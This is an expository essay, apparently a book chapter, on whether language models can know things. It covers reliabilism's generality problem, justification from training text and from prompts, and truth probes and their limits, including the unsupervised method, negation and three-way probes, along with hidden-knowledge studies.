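Reliabilists can't say whether a belief is justified until they say which process has to be reliable. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to many types. She is using her sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. People are good at the first two and generally bad at the third.

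The invented figures for Icelanders produce the same problem. Every description in this table fits the process that led to the guess about Halla.

| Type of process | Right answers |
|---|---|
| answering questions about Icelanders' birthplaces | 82% |
| answering "Reykjavík" by default | 70% |
| answering "Reykjavík" by default about people from Reykjavík | 100% |

The problem arises for good answers too. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital because a particular circuit, a set of components that work together, retrieves it. The model may be right about half the time on factual questions but 95% of the time on capitals, partly because it can fall back on naming a country's largest city, which is usually the capital. The circuit may be right almost every time it operates. The process that produced "Canberra" is therefore unreliable, fairly reliable or very reliable,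 depending on how we describe it. A benchmark score measures reliability only for the kind of process that the benchmark's questions happen to pick out.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general rule, produce believable verdicts, and not covertly introduce another theory, for instance by counting "belief based on adequate evidence" as a type of process. They thought the prospects for meeting all three were "worse than bleak".

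James Beebe proposed in 2004 that the relevant type should be the information-processing procedure the believer used, divided until no further division makes a statistical difference to its success. This works well at first for the sculptor, because it separates remembering from defaulting. But the default can be divided again into its use for people from Reykjavík, where it is always right, and its use for people from elsewhere, where it is always wrong. The reliability of the process then reflects only whether the answer is true. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson raised an objection of this kind in 2013.

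Olsson's own solution relies on common sense. Most people asked how Smith formed her belief would say that she saw the tree, and would not mention the weather or the window. In Martin Jönsson's experiments, which support this, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions largely agreed on the verb for what the characters had done. We have less reason to expect such agreement about language models, because people could say that a model "remembered" or "guessed" but can't watch it do either. Juan Comesaña replies that rival theories have the same problem, because anyone who says that a belief must be based on good evidence has to explain what makes it based on one thing and not another.

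Reliabilism is in one respect easier to apply to models than to people, because researchers can intervene on a model's components to find out which ones produced an answer. But reliabilists still have to decide how much of the mechanism to count as part of the process they are judging, and which questions to test it on.

### What could serve as a model's justification

A model's justification might lie in the text it learned from, the reasons it gives, the documents in its prompt or the mechanism that produced its answer.

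The argument that a model's justification depends partly on its training text draws on the philosophy of testimony. Sanford Goldberg argued in 2010 that when people believe what somebody tells them, their justification depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed the belief. By analogy, two models could go through the same internal steps, and only the one that learned from careful sources would be justified. But it is hard to connect an answer to its sources. An accurate article about Halla may be in the training data without having affected the answer. Researchers could remove the article and train the model again, as Oji and colleagues did with sentences about their chosen facts, but this is expensive for a large model. Other methods estimate which documents influenced an answer, though Fierro and colleagues say there is no agreement about which methods of justification are valid.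 Also, no document identified City 50337 as Paris, so a model that worked this out could be justified only by many documents together with whatever it did to combine them.

Reasons that a model gives after answering are weaker support because they may not have produced the answer, as Freedman and Toni's experiments suggested. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can influence the answer because it becomes part of the input, but it may still be wrong, or be right and have no effect.

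Documents in the prompt are easier to study because researchers control them. If a model treats a document as evidence, its confidence should respond. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this with the standard definition that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background information θ, exactly when

P(*H* | *E*, *θ*) > P(*H* | *θ*).

Evidence is irrelevant to a claim if it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text and measured the models' confidence in several ways, including asking them to state it. The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence and accuracy on 200 science questions.

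| Text in the prompt | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| genuine support | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| right answer reached by luck | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| text about another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| conflicting statements | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Genuine support raised confidence, as it should, but irrelevant text lowered it when it should have made no difference. The lucky texts are the closest to Gettier's cases, since the right answer they gave came from a guess or a vague memory. With these texts, GPT-4o got many more questions right but reported slightly less confidence than with no text.

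Somebody else's guess deserves little confidence, and GPT-4o's stated confidence is consistent with that, although Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle lucky evidence badly. Their two other measures, based on token probabilities and repeated sampling, did show a marginal rise in confidence. Every lucky text contained the right answer, so a model could do well by copying it. Testing whether a model recognises luck would also require guesses that turned out wrong. On school mathematics problems, the lucky texts had faulty working and a correct final answer. GPT-3.5 was right on 84.3% of these with 98.8% confidence, whereas GPT-4o was right on 54.0% with 83.0% confidence, which suggests that GPT-4o was more reluctant to accept the faulty working.

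The comparison with the formula has another weakness. The models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the text could change that answer. With conflicting text, GPT-3.5 was 93.1% confident on the mathematics problems but right only 2.3% of the time. It may have accepted the wrong answer that the text supported, in which case its confidence was in a different hypothesis. Both models are also much less capable than current ones, so the figures are more useful for designing such a test than for describing current models.

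### Context or memory?

A document can justify an answer only if the model used it. A model might have the right document in its prompt and still answer from memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer reported in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (February 2026) that probes could usually detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory.

The researchers picked out names in Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could produce each name without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to recall it to complete a sentence. If it couldn't, they left the name in for the model to copy. This gave them between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each completion came from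 memory or from the passage.

The probes were scored with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is averaged over the two sources. A perfect score is 1. Linear probes that combined all the layers scored 0.91–0.92 at the first word of the answer and 0.94–0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.67, so wording explains part of the difference but not most of it. The probes also reached an accuracy of 0.92–0.99 on two other sets of questions. When a model drew on the wrong source, its error rate rose by up to 70%, but drawing on the right source didn't guarantee a right answer.

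The names the models had to remember were also the names they were familiar with, so a probe could score well by detecting whether a name is familiar, without detecting where the model got it. The results on other questions make it less likely that familiarity is the whole explanation, especially since Brink and colleagues report that the probes also worked on prompts that contradicted what a model had learned.

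Even a perfect probe of this kind would not settle the sculptor's case, because the memory of Halla's birthplace and the default to "Reykjavík" both come from the weights, so the probe should label both as memory. The test that sorted the names would not separate them either, because a model counted as knowing a name if any of the three prompts produced it, even by a good guess. To separate them, researchers could replace the hidden states for Halla's name while the model runs, using the names of many other Icelanders born in different towns, one at a time. If the answer never changes, the model is probably using a default. If it changes to each person's birthplace, the model is using what it has learned about particular people.

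On a reliabilist or virtue account, this difference in mechanism is a good candidate for what separates knowledge from a lucky answer. It is less useful on an evidence-based account, since the model would have no access to the result unless somebody supplied it.

### Definitions for language models and a survey

Fierro and colleagues turned several of these accounts into definitions for language models. Under their justification-based definition, a model knows P if P is true, the model believes P, and the model or its inference is "partially interpretable (justified)". But an inference can be interpretable without being justified. The default to "Reykjavík", for example, looks like a guess because it is easy to interpret. Their proposed test is stricter than the definition, since it requires training text that clearly states P or reasoning that derives P from established claims.

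Fierro and colleagues applied this definition to the platypus. When asked to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, Llama-3 listed their fur and milk and concluded that they are. Fierro and colleagues judged the steps correct and said that, on this definition, the model knows that platypuses are mammals. Llama-3 also wrote that monotremes "are mammals that lay eggs", which supports reading its earlier claim about mammals as a generalisation with exceptions.

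Fierro and colleagues' virtue-based definition requires that the cause of the model's belief be "motivated only by truthfulness". They suggest using probes to check whether a model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable text, or looking for separate mechanisms for recalling and guessing. Neither test would show a motive, so both tests measure something closer to Sosa's competence than to Zagzebski's virtue. They accept that the justification-based and virtue-based definitions may be equivalent in practice.

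Fierro and colleagues get some attributions wrong. They credit the justified true belief (JTB) analysis to Nozick and say that Gettier was challenging Nozick's definition. Gettier cites Chisholm, who required adequate evidence, and A. J. Ayer, who required the right to be sure, and he suggests that Plato considered something similar. Nozick published his account 18 years after Gettier's paper, and it replaces justification with tracking the truth. They also present the sheep in the field as Gettier's example, but it is Chisholm's.

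The mistake about Williamson matters more. They call his view relativist and say it makes the truth of P depend on the agent. But Williamson holds that P must be true to be known, and that its truth doesn't depend on who knows it. Their definition requires only that P be in the model's "knowledge bank", and their formal version drops the principle that what is known is true. They advise against using the definition, but their objection applies to their own version, not to Williamson's.

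They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements based on the definitions. Among philosophers, 62% agreed with the virtue-based statement and 47% with the justification-based one, while 57% of computer scientists agreed with each. 52% of computer scientists agreed with the statement based on true belief, but 49% of philosophers disagreed. The "knowledge bank" definition was the least popular, and 84% of philosophers rejected it, but it is so far from Williamson's view that this is little evidence of what they think of his view.

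The survey then asked about language models. Respondents could also say that they were undecided or that the question was unclear.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, so most of those who denied that current models know things did not rule it out for all non-human entities. The groups were small, at roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so each percentage would have a margin of error of up to about 16 points even if the samples were random. The researchers instead recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts. The survey dates from 2024, and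 respondents were judging the models of that time.

### Knowledge without all three conditions

Crispin Sartwell avoids the question of what would justify a model's belief by dropping justification as a condition of knowledge. He argues that the goal of inquiry is true belief, and that justification is only a means of reaching it and of checking whether we have, so it is not part of knowledge.

Sartwell can still deny that the model's guess is knowledge, because a belief in his sense needs related beliefs, and the model has none about Halla in particular. But suppose the model confuses her with the swimmer and confidently states that the swimmer's school, parents and birthplace are Halla's. It might then have enough related beliefs for "Halla was born in Reykjavík" to count as a belief. Since the claim is true, Sartwell would have to say the model knows it, unless he objects that so many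 of the related beliefs are false.

Other philosophers recognise simpler kinds of knowledge alongside a demanding one. L. A. Paul has proposed a taxonomy that covers animal and machine knowledge, and Krzanowski and Lipińska distinguish several kinds of knowledge. Under any such scheme, saying that a model knows something is incomplete without saying which kind of knowledge it has.

Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a good grasp of how one came to have the belief. A model that remembers Halla's birthplace could have animal knowledge of it even if it can't tell answers it remembers from answers it gives by default. For reflective knowledge, it would also need some reliable way to tell that it had remembered this answer.

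## Reading a proposition from internal states

When a model's answers conflict, as they do about Sydney and Canberra, researchers can try to bypass them. They give the model a statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and train a probe to classify the statement as true or false from the model's hidden states.

### How to make a truth probe

The recipe that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* is typical.

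1. Collect labelled statements. One of their sets has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the hidden state at one layer, at the final full stop. By then the model has processed the whole statement.
3. Train a linear classifier on 70% of the statements. It subtracts the average hidden state *μ* from each hidden state *h* and computes p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a probability. Training adjusts the list of weights *w* until true statements get high probabilities and false ones low.
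4. Test the classifier on the remaining statements, and then on other topics.

Researchers call *w* a truth direction, because moving a hidden state along it raises the score.

The tests matter because a linear probe can generally match any labels, even random ones, when a hidden state has more numbers than there are training statements. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in this study, has 4,096 numbers, and the training set had only 1,116 statements. Success on new statements about cities shows that the probe has found a pattern that the true ones share, and success on another topic shows that the pattern isn't only about cities.

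The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

The researcher puts a proposition in the prompt and a truth probe classifies it as true or false, so the probe doesn't show which proposition the model is representing. A model that never comes up with "Canberra" by itself might still process "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differently from a false version of the sentence, much as people recognise names they can't recall.

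### Doing without labels

The labels record what the researchers believe, which may not match what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A researcher can check a map and label it false, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau. Statements whose truth is unknown can't be labeled at all.

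Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻), exactly one of which is true. They recorded the hidden state for each text and subtracted the average for all texts with the same ending, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe to minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

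*L* = [p(*x*⁺) − (1 − p(*x*⁻))]² + min{p(*x*⁺), p(*x*⁻)}².

The part in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the other part penalises pairs in which neither probability is low. That part would not work alone either, because a probe could make it zero by giving every text a probability of 0.

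Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 would give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is worse. To get an answer, Burns and colleagues average 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives 0.85 for "Yes".

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05, so we can't tell from the loss whether a high probability means true or false. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever interpretation gave more correct answers, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. On ten sets of questions, their probes were correct 71.2% of the time on average, slightly more often than the models' own answers, while probes trained with labels reached 83.7%.

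### Why a low loss does not identify truth

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these requirements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can. Let *h* be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with p(*x*⁺) = *h* and p(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Its loss is

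[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0 + 0.

This probe answers "yes" to every question about animals, so it classifies both "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" as true. It still achieves a perfect loss because its score always flips when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", which is all the loss measures.

The proof shows that such probes are possible, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A linear probe can't combine the topic of a question with its last word, so it works only if the hidden states already contain the combination. Linear probes failed on black and white Othello discs for the same reason.

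In experiments, probes sometimes picked up a feature other than the one researchers were looking for. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead. In another version, each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The researchers assigned her opinion at random, and the probes followed it. The researchers acknowledge that these probes might only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

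The results of a third experiment are harder to explain by word matching. The model had to name the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it did not include her answer for the final text. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Almost half of them gave the wrong answer expected of her when the text was about a company, but most did well on other topics.

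The feature that training finds seems to depend mostly on which one is most prominent in the hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with one that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the pairs differ most, and the two usually agreed. Subtracting the averages removes the most obvious difference between the texts in a pair, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes, the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

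Stricter logical requirements would rule out the animal probe, which gives contradictory answers about cats, but not the probe that tracks Alice's opinions, since those can be as consistent as anyone's. Representing what different groups of people believe should help a model predict internet text, so Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have the same problem.

### True, plausible or widely believed

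Training a probe on statements labeled true or false keeps it from detecting a random word such as "banana", because the word's presence does not match the labels. The probe may still detect a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements, such as whether a statement is plausible, whether most people believe it, or whether the current speaker would say it. To tell these apart, researchers need statements on which they differ.

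Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used negated statements to separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave to its text was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverged. Probes trained on truth did much better overall, so they had detected something besides plausibility.

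They could not separate truth from what people commonly believe, because all their statements were simple and uncontroversial. Adding common misconceptions to the test statements would help, but only if the model does not share them. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that scores that statement as true may be reading the model correctly, but the score will count as an error because the statement is labeled false.

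The way truth directions form may make them hard to separate from a speaker's opinions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a tiny one-layer network on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with false. The network first memorised individual facts, then, more slowly, learned to separate true from false statements linearly. This improved its predictions because knowing whether one statement was true helped predict the next. The researchers found supporting evidence in full-sized models. If this is why models track truth, they should also track what a given kind of writer accepts, since that helps predict the writer's next sentence even when the writer is wrong.

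### Other topics and the word "not"

In the larger LLaMA-2 models, truth probes transfer well between topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Transfer was worse in the model with 7 billion.

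Negation was harder. Levinstein and Herrmann had reported earlier in 2023 that an existing truth probe failed on statements containing "not", although the facts were the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe can mistake close association for truth. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *a* be +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. In "Paris is in France", both are +1, and in ordinary statements *a* always equals *t*. In "Paris is not in France", *a* is still +1 but *t* is −1, so in negated statements *a* = −*t*. A probe that scores statements by *ct* + *da* therefore gives

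- (*c* + *d*)*t* for ordinary statements, and
- (*c* − *d*)*t* for negated ones.

If *d* is positive and larger than *c*, the probe can classify every ordinary statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Training on both kinds forces *c* to be larger than *d*. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, their probes also improved on negated statements about Spanish.

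In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied to Levinstein and Herrmann that the weakness lay in the models rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, success required only an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe could succeed while still ranking many false statements above true ones.

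Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on ordinary statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. Up to layer 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it ranked false ones above true ones, as the algebra predicts for a probe that relies on association. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements well. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that does not reverse accounted for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the second accounted for more.

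Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for all their smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Some of what they attribute to a model's capability may therefore reflect how fully it had processed the word "not" by that layer, since a more capable model might do this in an earlier layer.

### Where truth directions run out

Even in the middle layers, probes can generalize poorly from simple statements to more complex ones. For example, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" is true, and checking it requires only facts of the kind that the probes handle easily. But a probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUROC of just 0.57 on statements about five, while one trained on statements about five reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

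In the earlier terminology, the model may represent each city's location explicitly and the truth of the count only implicitly. It has the information to work out the answer but may not have done so by the final full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, and the harder statements were also longer, so this is only one explanation. The model could also represent the truth of the count in a form that a linear probe can't read.

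The direction found for a statement can also depend on whether the model is asked to judge it. For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that the direction for a bare statement was almost at right angles (a cosine near 0) to the direction for a statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" The model may therefore be in a different state when it assesses a claim than when it only reads one.

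Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found similar divisions between subjects. They computed one direction each for school science, high-school biology and TruthfulQA, using right and wrong answers to 50 questions per direction. The three directions were nearly at right angles in two models with roughly 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and partly aligned in a third with 2 billion. The school science direction helped to pick right answers in related subjects, but not on TruthfulQA.

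Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several independent kinds of correctness. But the familiar answer is often wrong on TruthfulQA, which is about misconceptions, and often right on a science test. A direction that partly tracked familiarity would show the same pattern of transfer. On either explanation, these small models don't meet the uniformity standard for belief.

### Statements a model holds neither true nor false

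A probe with two labels must classify every statement as true or false, even one about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allow a third label, "neither". They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports it above some threshold, false if it supports the negation above some threshold, and neither if both fall short. If the thresholds were 80% and a model gave 50% to the statement and 50% to its negation, the label would be "neither".

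Researchers made up places, medicines and words, which no model could have learned about, and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". In tests of 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary two-way probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even though the researchers had given them a way to abstain. The probes also gave confident labels at the words "the" and "city", where the sentence does not yet contain a claim.

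Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe examines every word and combines three classifiers, one for each verdict. It did better, particularly on topics it wasn't trained on. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, as they would be if true and false were two ends of one scale. A low score on a two-way probe may therefore mean that the model represents the statement as false, that it doesn't represent it as either true or false, or that the probe doesn't work on that statement.

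Invented names are a doubtful substitute for real things a model doesn't know about, however, because a classifier could learn to detect strange words like "Staakess". A statement about a real but obscure person with an ordinary name would be a better test, and the researchers call for more natural examples. "Neither" also describes the model's attitude rather than the world, since Bissau is not in Congo whether or not a model has learned anything about it.

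### Decoded, used and believed

A successful probe shows that a property is decodable from the hidden states. The model may not use that information, and using it may not amount to believing the proposition.

A probe can show what a model encodes only if the pattern it detects comes from the model and not from the probe's own training. To check this, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the pattern came from the model's training. The probes could still be detecting plausibility or association rather than truth, since a model learns those in training too.

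Researchers test whether the model uses the property by altering its hidden states, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that labeled some statements TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", ran the prompt again, and copied hidden states, one at a time, from the Toronto run into the Chicago run. Copying the states at the end of the statement shifted the model's output towards "TRUE", so those states carried something that affected its answer.

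They then shifted these states along the truth directions that different probes had found. Let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. The effect of a shift on false statements is

(*D* after the shift − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

A result of 0 means that the shift left *D* for false statements unchanged, and 1 means that it raised *D* to its value for true ones. If *D* were −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.5 for false statements after the shift, the effect would be 1.1/1.4 ≈ 0.79. The table gives some results for LLaMA-2-13B on statements about Spanish words. The direction of a difference-of-means probe is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones.

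| Probe trained on | Kind of probe | Effect, false to true | Effect, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities, with negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| cities, with negations | ordinary linear classifier | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| cities, with negations | Burns and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The three probes trained on cities did about equally well at classifying the statements about Spanish, but shifting along their directions had very different effects. So a direction can be good for decoding without being the one the model mainly relies on. The last row weakens the evidence that the model was using truth. Its direction came from likely and unlikely text and made a poor truth probe, but shifting along it still changed the verdicts a lot. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true statements about Spanish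 words are nearly always the more probable ones (a correlation of 0.95). Negated statements would have been a better test.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a control when they shifted the hidden state just before a statement's final words, such as a place name. They measured how much more the shift changed the probability of the right ending than that of a random ending of the same length. Their own direction had a standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the difference of means. But the direction from another probe scored 0.411 even though that probe transferred poorly between topics, so changing a model's output is not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

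Researchers can also switch components off. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models ranked the right answer above the wrong one only 45–58% of the time, yet adding "not" shifted their output towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases. The researchers then blocked the later layers from using most of the earlier words. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, though this was the best result from many choices of layer. The experiment shows that the later layers counteracted information about "not" that the model had already processed, but it doesn't show that the model had beliefs about amphibians.

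To count as a belief, the state would have to do more than help a model mark statements TRUE or FALSE when prompted, since a model could do that by tracking what a reliable textbook would say. If the state were the model's own belief, it should stay much the same when a different character is speaking, and it should affect tasks that never mention truth. A researcher could shift the state for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" towards falsity and then ask for the tour of the world's capitals suggested earlier. If the tour went to Sydney, the state would be functioning partly as a belief. If only the TRUE/FALSE answer changed, the itinerary would have to depend on something else in the model that the truth probe had not detected.

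## When the answer does not follow the representation

A probe may rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" while the model still answers "Sydney". The model may fail to come up with the right word, or it may be bad at turning what it represents into an answer. Its developers may have trained it not to give that answer, or it may have no words for what it represents. The meaning of the claim that the model knew the answer depends on the cause.

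### Scoring knowledge by ranking answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured whether language models know more than they express. They treat knowing a fact as being able to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, let *A* be the set of right answers, in all their wordings, and *W* a set of plausible wrong ones. If a method *S* gives each answer a score, then

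*K* = (number of pairs *a*, *w* with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *w*)) / (|*A*| × |*W*|).

A *K* of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores give a *K* of about 0.5. The full definition averages *K* over all wordings of the question.

An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of generating the answer. An internal method may also use hidden states, as Gekhman and colleagues did with a linear probe. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a margin too large to be chance.

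One of the questions for Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows five of the six candidate answers, from most to least probable.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
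| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. "Volvo" has a higher probability than "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but a lower one than "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" has a lower probability than all three, so *K* = 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The probe scores both right answers above all three wrong ones, so *K* = 6/6 = 1 by that measure.

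Gekhman and colleagues call a *K* of 1 perfect knowledge, but *K* depends only on the order of the scores. The probe's score is supposed to be the probability that an answer is right, and here every score is below 0.5. Taken at face value, the scores mean that even "Volvo Buses" is probably wrong. Ranking an answer first is therefore not enough for the outright belief that the JTB analysis requires.

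### Ranked first but never said

The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions asking who married someone, made a product, wrote a book or released a musician's records. The researchers chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model grade them. For 64% of questions, the right answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it from their dataset.

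The probe had a higher average *K* than any external method for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

An answer with probability *p* does not appear in 1,000 samples with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 0.004% if *p* is 1%, but 37% if *p* is 0.1%, so some of the missing answers may simply be rare. Either way, somebody who asked the model a few times would be very unlikely to see them.

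The researchers gave the probe an advantage over the external methods by training only the probe on 2,000 questions, each with a labeled right and wrong answer. They kept the tested facts out of this training, so the probe could not have learned from the labels who married whom. But it could have learned which answers tend to fit, for instance that a book with a Swedish title probably has a Swedish author. Measuring only the probability the model assigned to each answer would not explain the 9%, because the model assigned those answers very low probabilities and the probe would have ranked them low.

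The gap also depends on which external methods the researchers tried. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the study tested only three. The best one showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability that the model would say it was. Llama's gap is small because this method did much better than the other two for that model. Llama could often confirm an answer that it was unlikely to give, so asking it to check answers revealed much of what it left unsaid.

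Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question to save computation, although their definition covers every wording. Faghih and colleagues found that models often get one wording right and another wrong, so a model that never gives an answer to one wording may give it to another.

Probes of this kind may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disrupted hidden states at different layers and found that models rely on the same components for right answers as for wrong answers that come from strong associations. It concludes that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. This is a serious problem for probes that compare answers to different questions, since they can do well by detecting which subjects are familiar. The problem is less serious for *K*, which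 compares answers to the same question. In the bus example, the misleading association is with BMW, and the probe ranked "BMW" below both right answers.

### Recognition and recall

The ranking test includes the right answer among the options, so it tests recognition rather than recall. A woman who cannot think of an actor's name may pick it out of a list at once. We would naturally say she knew the name all along, unless it was the only plausible one on the list.

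Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge a model can state in some contexts but not others. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text leading up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. The standard for recall was stricter, requiring success on all four questions about a fact. The models failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first and 11–12% with reasoning.

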